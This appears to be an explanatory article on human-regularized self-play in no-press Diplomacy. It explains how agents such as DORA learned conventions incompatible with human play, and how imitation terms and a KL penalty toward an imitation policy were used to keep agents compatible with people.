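# Human-regularized self-play in Diplomacy: strong play, human conventions and the KL penalty

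## Diplomacy, self-play and learning from human games

Human-regularized self-play is a method for training programs to play games in which players must cooperate with some of their rivals. The program, or agent, improves by playing copies of itself and is penalized when its play departs from a model of how people play. Researchers at Meta AI developed the method for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, because agents that learned by self-play alone cooperated badly with human-like partners. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that two agents trained with such a penalty played at expert level in a tournament with people. The experiments are also of interest outside Diplomacy because developers of language models use a penalty of the same mathematical form.

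### Rules and scoring

The players command Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe with 75 provinces. Of these, 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each power starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. Players who capture more centres can build more units. The game uses no dice. In the ordinary game, the players talk privately before every turn, make promises and often break them. In no-press Diplomacy, they communicate only through their moves.

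Each turn, every player secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit's hold or move. A fleet can also carry an army across water. All units have equal strength, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender, but each supporting unit adds its strength to the unit it supports. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place, and both bounce back. If France also orders its unit in Marseille to support the move from Paris, two units beat one and the French army enters Burgundy. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseille from Piedmont, which cuts the support, so the French and German armies bounce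 again.

A support order names both the unit it supports and that unit's destination. If the German army in Munich supports Paris into Burgundy, and France sends Marseille to Burgundy instead, the German order does nothing. Allies who can talk agree on who moves, but in no-press games, where players can't talk, they have to guess and often guess wrong. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, counted support orders in a large collection of human games. In no-press games, 14.7% of support orders went to another power's unit, and only 7.7% of those made the difference between success and failure. In games with private messages, the corresponding figures were 14.4% and 23.6%. No-press players can still communicate crudely through their orders. A support order can propose an alliance, and an impossible order to convoy a unit to Switzerland proposes a draw.

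A game without a winner ends when the surviving players agree to a draw. The usual way to score a draw in this research is the sum-of-squares system, in which player $i$, holding $C_i$ centres, receives

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Suppose three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres. The squares are 256, 100 and 64, which add up to 420, so the scores are 61.0%, 23.8% and 15.2%. (A common alternative, draw-size scoring, would give each survivor a third.)

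The seven players' scores in a game always add up to 100%, so equally good players average one seventh, or about 14.3%. This figure is the parity line in nearly every result on Diplomacy agents. It holds only when averaged over all seven powers, because the starting positions are unequal. In the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%.

### Why a fixed total leaves room for cooperation

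In a two-player game with a fixed total, the players have nothing to negotiate about because one player's gain is the other's loss. When seven players compete for a fixed total, as in Diplomacy, any two of them can gain together at the expense of the rest.

In the earlier position with 16, 10 and 8 centres, the two trailing players can work together and each capture one centre from the leader. The counts then become 14, 11 and 9. The second player's score rises from 23.8% to 30.4% and the third's from 15.2% to 20.4%. But the second player can instead wait until its partner's units have moved against the leader and then take two of the partner's centres, which leaves 16, 12 and 6 and gives the second player 33.0%. Games in which players gain by cooperating but can sometimes gain more by betraying each other are called mixed-motive. Diplomacy is an extreme case because its rules make it almost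 impossible for a player to win without help from others, who lose if that player wins.

### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A small position illustrates most of the vocabulary. An Italian army in Burgundy threatens both France, which has an army in Paris, and Germany, which has one in Munich. France and Germany can drive the Italians out if one of them attacks and the other supports the attack. If both attack, all three units are equally strong and nothing moves, and if both support, the Italians stay because nobody attacks them.

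A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Under its policy here, France might attack with probability 0.9 and support with probability 0.1. Some randomness is useful in a game of simultaneous moves, because opponents can exploit a predictable player. In the full game, an action is a set of orders for all of a player's units. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has more than $10^{14}$ combinations. Most agents therefore compare only a short list of actions proposed by a neural network.

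A *value function* estimates how well each player will do from a given position. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained one that takes in the board and produces an expected score for each of the seven players, with the scores adding up to 1. If an Italian army leaves Burgundy, the estimates for France and Germany should go up. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how everyone will play for the rest of the game.

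*Self-play* means training an agent by having it play against or with copies of itself. In Diplomacy, the same network plays all seven powers, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more probable. If the copies playing France and Germany happen to coordinate on a French attack on Burgundy with German support, training reinforces both the attack and the support.

An *imitation policy* is instead trained on human games, a method also called behavioural cloning. Training adjusts the network to make the orders people gave as probable as possible, without using the score. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet, the first neural imitation agent for Diplomacy, on 156,468 human games, of which 33,279 were standard no-press games. In the Burgundy position, such a policy would attack about as often as people did in similar positions.

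A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against given, fixed policies of the other players. France's best response is to attack from Paris if Germany is certain to support that attack, but to support Germany if Germany is certain to attack from Munich. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can be arbitrarily poor against any other policies.

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. The Burgundy example has two equilibria without randomness: France attacks and Germany supports, or Germany attacks and France supports. Each is a *convention*, a way to coordinate that works only if the other players follow it too. If a French player is used to the first convention and a German player to the second, both will attack and the Italian unit will stay in place. Two-player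 games with a fixed total payoff don't have this problem, because an equilibrium policy in those games protects its player against any opponent. In Diplomacy, self-play can settle on conventions that no human uses.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

A penalty for departing from human play needs a measure of departure. The Diplomacy researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a fixed *anchor policy* $\tau$, here the imitation policy, it is

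$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The sum runs over all actions $a$, and it is zero when the two policies are equal.

Suppose that the anchor attacks Burgundy with probability 0.9 and supports with probability 0.1, while the agent has drifted to 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51.$$

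Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37.$$

The order of the two policies in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ matters because the first policy's probabilities weight the divergence. It grows large when the agent often does what people rarely do, but rises fairly little when the agent drops a human habit. Suppose the anchor attacks with probability 0.9 and supports with probability 0.1. An agent that always attacks never supports, yet its divergence from the anchor is only $\ln(1/0.9)\approx 0.11$. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, would be infinite. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ becomes infinite only if the agent plays an order to which the anchor gives probability zero.

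In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) base their penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. They chose this direction because it made the analysis and programming easier, and they did not find the exact form critical in their applications.

### Human-like, strong and human-compatible

The claim that an agent "plays well with humans" combines three properties that researchers measure differently.

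An agent is *human-like* if it predicts human moves well. Researchers usually measure this by how often the agent's most probable order matches the human's in games kept out of training. Accuracies are comparable only when they come from the same procedure, because the details change the result a good deal. DipNet predicted 61.3% of single orders when it could see the human's earlier orders from the same turn, 47.5% when it had to build on its own predictions, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders.

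An agent is *strong* if it scores well against a given set of opponents. It is *human-compatible* if it scores well when the other players are human.

An imitation policy can predict human moves well and still play worse than the people it imitates. The clearest evidence is from chess, where players have ratings. Jacob and colleagues examined Maia, a family of imitation models that held the record for predicting human chess moves. The strongest Maia model learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays clearly below their level, except in very fast chess, where people have little time to calculate. This exception suggests that a network can copy the moves people find by calculating without doing the calculation itself, so it errs in positions where the right move depends on working out what follows.

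The evidence for Diplomacy is less direct but supports the same conclusion. When DipNet was the best agent available, Anthony and colleagues judged Diplomacy programs far weaker than human players. In a pool of eight agents that Jacob and colleagues assembled, an imitation policy newer than DipNet averaged a score of 7.9%, about half of what it would average if all players were equally strong.

An agent can also become less human-like than the imitation policy it started from and still be highly compatible with humans, at least by score. Gray and colleagues built SearchBot on top of an imitation policy. On each turn it takes the most probable human actions as candidates, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and plays its part of that equilibrium. SearchBot averaged 26.6% over 116 anonymous games against people on webdiplomacy.net and ranked 17th among 901 no-press players there.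 Jacob and colleagues later found that this kind of search predicts human moves much less accurately than the imitation policy underneath it.

### Two ways of testing an agent

Games against people are slow and expensive, so most published comparisons pit programs against programs. Two designs dominate.

In the *one-versus-six test*, one agent plays among six copies of another. Either agent can be the one playing alone, so each pair produces two results, which can differ enormously. Jacob and colleagues describe the test in evolutionary terms, as measuring whether a single newcomer can invade a population. A score above 14.3% means that it can. A low score is harder to interpret. The six copies share all their conventions, so the score alone can't show whether the newcomer failed because its tactics are bad or because it follows different conventions and, for example, supports the wrong unit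 in Burgundy.

The test also doesn't give a single ranking of agents. Anthony and colleagues trained two agents, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, by starting from an imitation policy and repeatedly computing approximate best responses to earlier versions. One FPPI-2 among six copies of FPPI-1 scored 22.4%, while one FPPI-1 among six copies of FPPI-2 scored 4.5%. But among six copies of DipNet, the stand-in for human players, FPPI-1 scored 26.4% and FPPI-2 only 19.4%.

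The *mixed-pool test* draws all seven players at random from a collection of agents and reports each agent's average. It rewards robustness, since an agent cannot do well by exploiting the quirks of a single opponent. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the pool. In their 2022 paper Bakhtin and colleagues used eight baseline agents, all of which relied on human imitation somewhere in their design. A good score in that pool is evidence of good play with human-like programs, and whether it carries over to people is a separate question. SearchBot's results give an idea of how much depends on the company:

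| SearchBot's opponents | Average score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of DipNet | 49.4% | Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* |
| People on webdiplomacy.net | 26.6% | Gray and colleagues |
| Pool of eight agents, most of them older | 13.4% | Jacob and colleagues |
| Pool of eight newer search agents | 7% | Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022 |

Researchers still test agents against pools of other programs. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model for no-press play and reported that it outperformed Cicero, Meta's best-known Diplomacy agent, in such a test. The test measured the model's strength, but not its compatibility with human players.

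Only games with people measure human-compatibility directly, and the measurements are imprecise. The 2022 tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, 50 for each of the four agents. The standard error on each agent's average score was three or four percentage points, too large to distinguish two agents of nearly equal skill.

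## Why self-play from scratch learned conventions that humans do not share

Programs that learned entirely from self-play have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. They could do without human games because chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games. The same reasoning doesn't hold when players can gain by cooperating, as they can in Diplomacy. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA, the first agent to learn no-press Diplomacy without human data. It did very well among copies of itself but badly among agents that had learned from people.

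### Why two opponents need no common convention

Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first player follows policy $x$ and the second follows policy $y$. If the total is fixed, the second player does best by making $u$ as small as possible. Suppose one run of self-play ends in the equilibrium $(x_1,y_1)$ and another run ends in $(x_2,y_2)$. Then

$$u(x_1,y_1)\;\ge\;u(x_2,y_1)\;\ge\;u(x_2,y_2).$$

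The first inequality holds because $x_1$ is a best response to $y_1$. The second holds because $y_2$ is a best response to $x_2$, so any other reply leaves the first player at least as much. Exchanging the two runs gives

$$u(x_2,y_2)\;\ge\;u(x_1,y_2)\;\ge\;u(x_1,y_1),$$

and both lines can be true only if all four payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and a player from one run can face an opponent from the other run without losing anything. Equilibria with this property are called interchangeable.

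An equilibrium policy also protects its player against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium. Since $y_1$ is the most damaging reply to $x_1$, every other reply leaves the first player with at least $u(x_1,y_1)$. In a balanced game, the player therefore does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. A policy designed to exploit a weak opponent may win more from that opponent, but the program needs no knowledge of the people it will meet to guarantee itself at least $u(x_1,y_1)$.

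### Two allies who must pick the same target

Now suppose that two allies must each decide, without talking, whether to attack Austria or Turkey. Each receives 1 if they pick the same target and 0 otherwise. The game has three equilibria: both attack Austria, both attack Turkey, or each tosses a coin. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium because neither target is better against a partner who chooses at random. The first two are worth 1 to each ally and the third only 0.5, so equilibria no longer have equal value. They aren't interchangeable either, because an ally trained to attack Austria scores 0 with one trained to attack Turkey, even though each scored perfectly with its own partner.

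A fixed total payoff doesn't remove the coordination problem if a third player bears the loss. If that player loses 2 whenever the two allies match, the three players' payoffs always add up to zero, but each ally still has to guess what the other will choose.

The problem grows quickly with the number of choices. Suppose a game contains ten independent choices of this kind and each training run settles each of them by chance. Two separately trained agents then agree on all ten with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Agreement could be more likely if something in the game pushes every run towards the same answer. But even if two runs agreed on each choice 90% of the time, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time. Longer training would not make the agents agree, because each already scores perfectly with its own copies and its training games contain no evidence that another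 convention exists.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, demonstrated the effect in three small simulated worlds. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. The agents learned to keep to the left of the road in some of the 20 training runs and to the right in others. An agent placed among nine drivers from a run with the other convention earned less than it did among the agents it had trained with.

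In the second world, a speaker could see which of three landmarks was the goal, and a listener had to go to it. The speaker could send one of 20 symbols, so there are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Pairs that trained together did well, but speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate.

In the third, two agents could gather plants worth 1 point each or catch a stag worth 5 points to each agent, but only if they stepped on it at the same moment. Every run of ordinary self-play settled on gathering plants, because the partner hunted badly early in training and hunting alone wasn't worthwhile. Self-play can therefore consistently favour one convention even when another is better or is the one that future partners use.

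In Diplomacy, allies choose, for example, which of them attacks, which supports and in which region they fight. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that, because a support order must match the move exactly, each way of dividing the work may be a separate stable equilibrium. Human players use only some of these equilibria.

### Why self-play succeeded at six-player poker

The number of players alone does not determine whether self-play succeeds. In 2019, Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built around self-play, defeated human experts at six-player poker, even though the theory of two-player games did not guarantee this result.

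Anthony and colleagues argue that poker is a special case because most players fold early in a hand, often leaving only two, and because the rules forbid collusion. Poker players therefore have little use for conventions about helping others. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are crucial. On this account, self-play becomes unreliable when a player's result depends on coordinating with others, and having many players matters mainly because it creates occasions for coordination.

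This explanation came after the result, and poker differs from Diplomacy in many other ways. DORA allows a closer comparison because its developers trained it on both a two-player variant of Diplomacy and the seven-player game, with the same map and orders and nearly the same algorithm.

### The search that DORA inherited from SearchBot

DORA chooses its moves by a search that Gray and colleagues had developed for SearchBot. The search treats each turn as a small game that lasts one move, and a value function scores the boards that can result. It looks for an equilibrium among the candidate actions by *regret matching*, an algorithm that repeatedly plays the small game in simulation and keeps a running total, called regret, for every action. The regret $R^t(a)$ after $t$ rounds measures how much more the player would have earned by always choosing $a$ than by following its actual policy.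 In the next round the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

$$\pi^t(a)=\frac{\max\{0,R^t(a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\max\{0,R^t(a')\}}.$$

If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random. After each round, with $v(a)$ standing for what action $a$ would have earned against the others' actual choices, the update is

$$R^{t+1}(a)=R^t(a)+v(a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^t(a')\,v(a').$$

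In the game of the two allies, this algorithm reliably finds a convention, but which one depends on chance. Both allies begin by tossing a coin to choose a target. Suppose both get Austria. For each of them, Austria would have earned 1, Turkey 0 and the coin toss 0.5 on average, so Austria's regret becomes $+0.5$ and Turkey's $-0.5$. From then on, both attack Austria every time. If both first get Turkey, they settle on Turkey in the same way. If they get different targets, both switch, mismatch again and return to tossing coins, until they happen to match.

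In two-player games whose payoffs always add up to the same total, the average policy from regret matching converges to a Nash equilibrium. In general, regret matching guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a weaker condition in which the players' choices may depend on one another and no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

The agent plays its own part of the search result and assumes that the other six players will play theirs. This assumption was reasonable for SearchBot because human games had shaped everything the search used. Gray and colleagues trained its imitation policy on 46,148 games from webdiplomacy.net, learning only from players with above-average ratings. This policy supplied the candidate actions, usually five per unit. It also played out the next two or three movement phases for every player, after which a value function trained on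 human games scored the board. The search was unlikely to settle on a way of cooperating that people never use, because such actions were seldom among the candidates. Even with only two candidates per player, SearchBot scored far more against six DipNets than the 20.2% that its imitation policy scored without search.

### How DORA learns from random play

DORA replaces every component trained on human data with one it learns from its own games. Its *proposal network* suggests candidate actions, and its value network estimates each player's final score. Both start with random parameters. In a short first phase, DORA draws candidates at random from all legal actions and trains the value network to predict how the games end. The main phase then repeats the following steps.

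At each position, the proposal network generates 250 actions for every player, and the search keeps the 50 most likely. Regret matching runs for 256 rounds on these candidates and produces an approximate equilibrium $\sigma$ for the turn. Each copy of DORA usually plays its strategy in $\sigma$. To vary the games, it instead plays a random candidate one time in ten, and more often in the opening moves.

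The value network then learns from the search. If $s$ is the current board and $f(s,a)$ the board after the players' joint action $a$, the update is

$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V(s)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\sum_a \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the network values France's position at 0.20 in the middle of a game, when there is no reward yet. With probability 0.6 the equilibrium leads to boards worth 0.30 to France, and with probability 0.4 to boards worth 0.10. Without discounting, the new target is 0.22, and training moves the estimate in that direction. In this way, information about how games end works back to earlier positions. Bakhtin and colleagues call the procedure deep Nash value iteration.

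The proposal network learns to predict $\sigma$, so actions in the equilibrium become more likely candidates and the rest drop out of the list. An accident of the search can therefore become a convention. For example, if the equilibrium included France attacking with German support but not the reverse, later searches will tend to consider only the first arrangement.

This loop can miss good actions. If the proposal network gives one almost no probability, the search never tries it and cannot learn its value. In one game of the two-player variant, a French army stood in Tyrolia, next to Austria's centres, and exactly two of Austria's more than four million valid actions would have destroyed it. Human players soon found them, but an early version of the agent did not, so it rated the French position as strong.

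DORA's remedy is a procedure called *double oracle* (DORA stands for Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration). After the search has found an equilibrium, DORA builds a pool of 1,000 new actions for one player by taking likely actions, picking a random place on the map, and giving new orders to the player's units next to it. It then finds the action in the pool that scores best against the other players' equilibrium policies. If that action improves the player's value by more than a small threshold, DORA adds it to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again. Changing likely actions locally matters because a random combination of orders is almost always useless. In the two-player variant, training without double oracle reached an Elo rating of 927, double oracle with random actions reached 956, and double oracle with local changes reached 1,023, each with a standard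 error of 13.

DORA learned only from games in which its own networks controlled every player, so its training included no human play. Every search assumed that all players would follow the same equilibrium.

### Two players: France against Austria

Only France and Austria play in the two-player variant, which uses the full map and the usual rules for orders and victory. As expected, self-play worked here. Bakhtin and colleagues invited some of the variant's best players on webdiplomacy.net, and five, ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th, played against DORA. They could practise against it as often as they liked before the 26 games that counted, of which DORA played 13 as France and 13 as Austria.

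DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, which often wins only about a third of games between equally strong agents. Its overall score was 87%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The researchers also calculated a score that removes some of the luck. On each turn, they compared the value of the action DORA drew from its policy with the average value of the actions it could have drawn, and subtracted the difference from the final result. They had committed to this correction before assembling the human results. It lowered DORA's score to 78%, so DORA had been somewhat lucky, but it still won far more than half.

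However, DORA was far from an exact equilibrium. An opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of their games, and 85.8% when DORA also used double oracle during play. Its training was incomplete and it lacked the full protection against exploitation that an exact equilibrium would provide, but DORA was still stronger than the best human players in this game, where nobody needs an ally.

### Seven players

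In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one DORA among six copies of another agent, and one copy of that agent among six DORAs. One of these other agents, HumanDNVI-NPU, learned by a similar method but started from human play. Scores and standard errors are percentages, and parity is 14.3%.

| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
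|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 ± 2.6 | – | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| DORA | 22.8 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 1.5 | – | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6 ± 2.6 | 36.3 ± 2.4 | 3.2 ± 0.7 | – |

HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3% among SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 0.5% among copies of HumanDNVI-NPU, as expected when one agent is simply stronger. DORA and SearchBot, however, each did worse than parity when playing alone among copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0%, somewhat below parity, and SearchBot scored 1.1%. The same was true of DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU, at 2.2% and 3.2%.

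A second training run gave the most direct evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again with the same algorithm but a different random seed, which changes the random choices made during training. One copy from the original run scored 7.5% (± 1.0) among six copies from the new run, and one copy from the new run scored 3.2% (± 0.7) among six from the original. If one run had produced a better player, that player, as the outsider, should have scored above 14.3%, which is an equal share among seven players, but neither did. The two agents had the same design, network size and kind of training, yet they could not play well with each other.

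### Was DORA simply a weak player?

DORA may instead have scored poorly among SearchBots because it had not learned the seven-player game well. That game is much harder to learn than the two-player variant. Seven-player games were four to five times longer, and computing each equilibrium took three times as many operations. The researchers used smaller networks to save time, and they had to use sampling to estimate many quantities that they could calculate exactly for two players.

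One experiment shows that this explanation is partly right. An agent trained from scratch for 300,000 updates without double oracle scored 3.5% (± 0.9) among six SearchBots and 13.6% among six DipNets. After 60,000 more updates with double oracle, it scored 8.0% (± 1.4) and 21.9%. Double oracle is a better way of discovering moves and uses no human data, so at least part of the agent's deficit among these human-like opponents had been a lack of skill. DORA, after 600,000 updates, may have had more to gain.

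For their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts to assess a retrained DORA without telling them which agent it was. Each expert received seven games that DORA had played in a tournament with people, one as each power. All three judged it poor. One complained of bad openings and bad tactics. Another wrote that it made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", which unfamiliar conventions for cooperating would not explain. But the experts also described failures of coordination. DORA annoyed many players by attacking too many of them at once, and in one game as Turkey it repeatedly seemed to rely on Russia not attacking. DORA's average score in the tournament was 13%, close to parity.

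But weakness alone can't explain the results in the other direction. A lone SearchBot, an agent that ranked near the top of a website for human players, scored 49.4% among six DipNets but only 1.1% among six DORAs. DipNet really is a weaker player, and if DORA had also played badly in every respect, SearchBot should have profited from its mistakes too. Weakness is even harder to accept as the reason the two DORA runs failed to play well with each other, since both had been through the same training.

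A third explanation is that an agent trained only on its own games may misjudge positions that its copies never reach. Among SearchBots, DORA faced unfamiliar boards as well as unfamiliar partners, and its value network may have been inaccurate on those boards. The scores do not distinguish this explanation from incompatible conventions. The one-versus-six tests did not track which supports each agent offered or which of them its neighbours matched, so they show that the agents were incompatible but not exactly where.

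DORA may not have reached an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with DORA converging "roughly" to an equilibrium very different from the human one. Regret matching doesn't guarantee this convergence with seven players, and the two-player agent was exploitable even though the theory does apply to two-player games. The evidence supports the claim that separate runs learned ways of playing that work well among agents that share them but badly among agents that don't. The argument about equilibria explains why this can happen and why more computing power alone would not necessarily prevent it.

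### Why starting from human play was not enough

An obvious remedy is to start self-play from an imitation policy, so that training begins with human conventions and only has to make them stronger. The researchers tried two versions.

*HumanDNVI* started with proposal and value networks trained on human games, then trained both further by deep Nash value iteration, without double oracle. *HumanDNVI-NPU* ("no proposal update") took its candidate actions from the fixed human policy throughout training. It also trained a new proposal network on the results of the search, but used that network only in test games. The search in its training games therefore always chose among actions that people were likely to play.

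Both agents scored above parity among SearchBots, and HumanDNVI-NPU did so by a wide margin. The network design doesn't explain this success, because a version of SearchBot retrained with the same design scored only 13.9% there. But both agents scored lower after further training:

| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6 ± 2.6 | 36.3 ± 2.4 |
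| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4 ± 2.5 | 34.3 ± 2.3 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9 ± 2.6 | 28.4 ± 2.3 |
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6 ± 2.4 | 20.5 ± 2.0 |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3 ± 2.3 | 18.6 ± 2.0 |

Between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, HumanDNVI-NPU lost nearly eight percentage points among SearchBots and nearly ten among DipNets. Each loss is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. HumanDNVI's losses are smaller and could be noise. The difference between the two agents is much clearer. After 100,000 updates, the version with the fixed human proposals scored 34.3% among SearchBots, and the version that updated them scored 20.5%. Bakhtin and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and their best version combined fixed proposals with early stopping, which means ending the training before the drift has gone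 far. (An agent that kept the human proposals even in its test games was weaker than HumanDNVI-NPU at every stage.)

The 2022 paper adds evidence that the policies moved away from human play. Falling scores against human-like agents don't establish this alone, because they could come from some general defect of long training. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained these agents and measured, at several points in training, how often each agent's most probable order matched a human's in about 630 held-out games. DORA and DNVI, the retrained counterpart of HumanDNVI, matched human orders less often as training went on. Lower accuracy doesn't always make an agent incompatible with humans, as SearchBot's results with people show, but these agents also scored poorly against human-like opponents. In the mixed pool of human-like agents, the three retrained agents scored higher the more tightly human data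 had constrained them: 13% for DORA, 15% for DNVI and 20% for the version with fixed proposals, each with a standard error of one point.

A human starting point determines only where training begins. Every later update rewards success among the agent's own copies, and the copies change together. If they all drift to a new way of arranging supports, none of them does worse, so no update moves them back to the human convention.

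There were hints of this in earlier Diplomacy agents. Paquette and colleagues trained their imitation agent DipNet further by self-play, for about 20,000 updates. Its overall rating barely changed, but its cooperation became less effective. In games among copies of the agent, the share of support orders that went to another power's unit rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, while the share of those orders that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

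This result differs from DORA's and suggests that self-play can harm play with people in more than one way. Agents that had switched to a new convention should still match their supports well when playing with each other. Paquette and colleagues' agents matched them worse even then, which suggests that self-play had damaged their ability to cooperate without teaching them another convention. The researchers compare this to the known failure of simple reinforcement learning to discover cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain by cooperating but are tempted to defect.

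Anthony and colleagues' agents also started from imitation. Their scores in games with six DipNets rose quickly, then levelled off, but they continued to improve throughout training against a mixture of 15 agents trained by reinforcement learning. Later in training, they therefore learned something about playing with agents like themselves that helped little in games with DipNets, which imitate people.

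In experiments by Anthony and colleagues, an agent playing among six others trained by the same algorithm averaged between 12.7% and 14.4%, depending on the algorithm, which is close to parity. DORA's two runs scored 3.2% and 7.5%. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the scoring rules and training methods differed. But Anthony and colleagues' agents had all started from the same kind of human imitation, and during training they drew half of their candidate actions from the original imitation policy. Human play seems to have given separate runs enough in common to play together.

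### Using a few observations to select a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a remedy before DORA existed. They assumed that the group an agent will join already follows some equilibrium and that the agent can see a few examples of the group's behaviour. Even if there are far too few examples to learn a policy by imitation, they can be enough to identify the group's convention, and the agent can learn the rest through self-play.

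Their method, observationally augmented self-play, adds an imitation term to the training objective. If $D_i$ is the set of observed situations $s$ and actions $a$ for player $i$, the agent is trained to increase

$$\text{expected reward}+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s).$$

The second term is larger when the policy gives the observed actions a high probability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough to make training settle on the correct side of the road. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play produced bad drivers. In the stag hunt, where ordinary self-play never discovered joint hunting, a moderate number of examples often led the agents to it. They then earned more than pairs that had trained together without examples. These tests show that the method can select a convention, but they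 used only other programs as partners, so they don't show that it works with people.

The imitation term remains in the objective throughout training, whereas HumanDNVI used human data only at the start. Lerer and Peysakhovich also studied the weaker remedy of using observations only to set the starting policy. They proved that this never makes the observed convention harder to reach, and can make it easier, in a class of two-player games where the reward for following a convention rises as one's partner follows it more closely. The proof assumes a simple learning process in which players take turns computing exact best responses. Diplomacy meets none of these conditions, and there the influence of the human starting policy faded during training.

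A permanent imitation term changes the game that the agents are solving, and can add equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example with five agents who each choose A or B and earn one point for every other agent who chose the same. Without randomness, the only stable outcomes are that all choose A or all choose B. If training forces one agent to choose A, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B, because each of them earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching. Reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training can avoid this problem, though a constant weight didn't cause it in their three games. Other researchers have tried to make agents compatible with people without any human data, with some success in simpler games.

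## The penalty for departing from human play

HumanDNVI lost its human conventions because human data shaped only the start of its training. Jacob and colleagues instead made human play part of the objective. When choosing a move, their agent looked for a high score but was penalized for departing from the imitation policy. The penalty applied only to choosing moves during a game, and the agent's networks had learned from human games without any self-play.

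DeepMind had already used a penalty of this kind to train AlphaStar, which reached expert level at StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, and its developers then penalized it during self-play for departing from the imitation policy, to help it explore and to keep its strategies diverse. Jacob and colleagues used the penalty to keep their agent's play close to that of humans.

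### The objective

If player $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, the player's penalized score is

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The weight converts divergence into score, so its effect depends on the scoring scale. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so with $\lambda=0.1$, a divergence of 0.5 lowers the objective as much as losing five percentage points of score.

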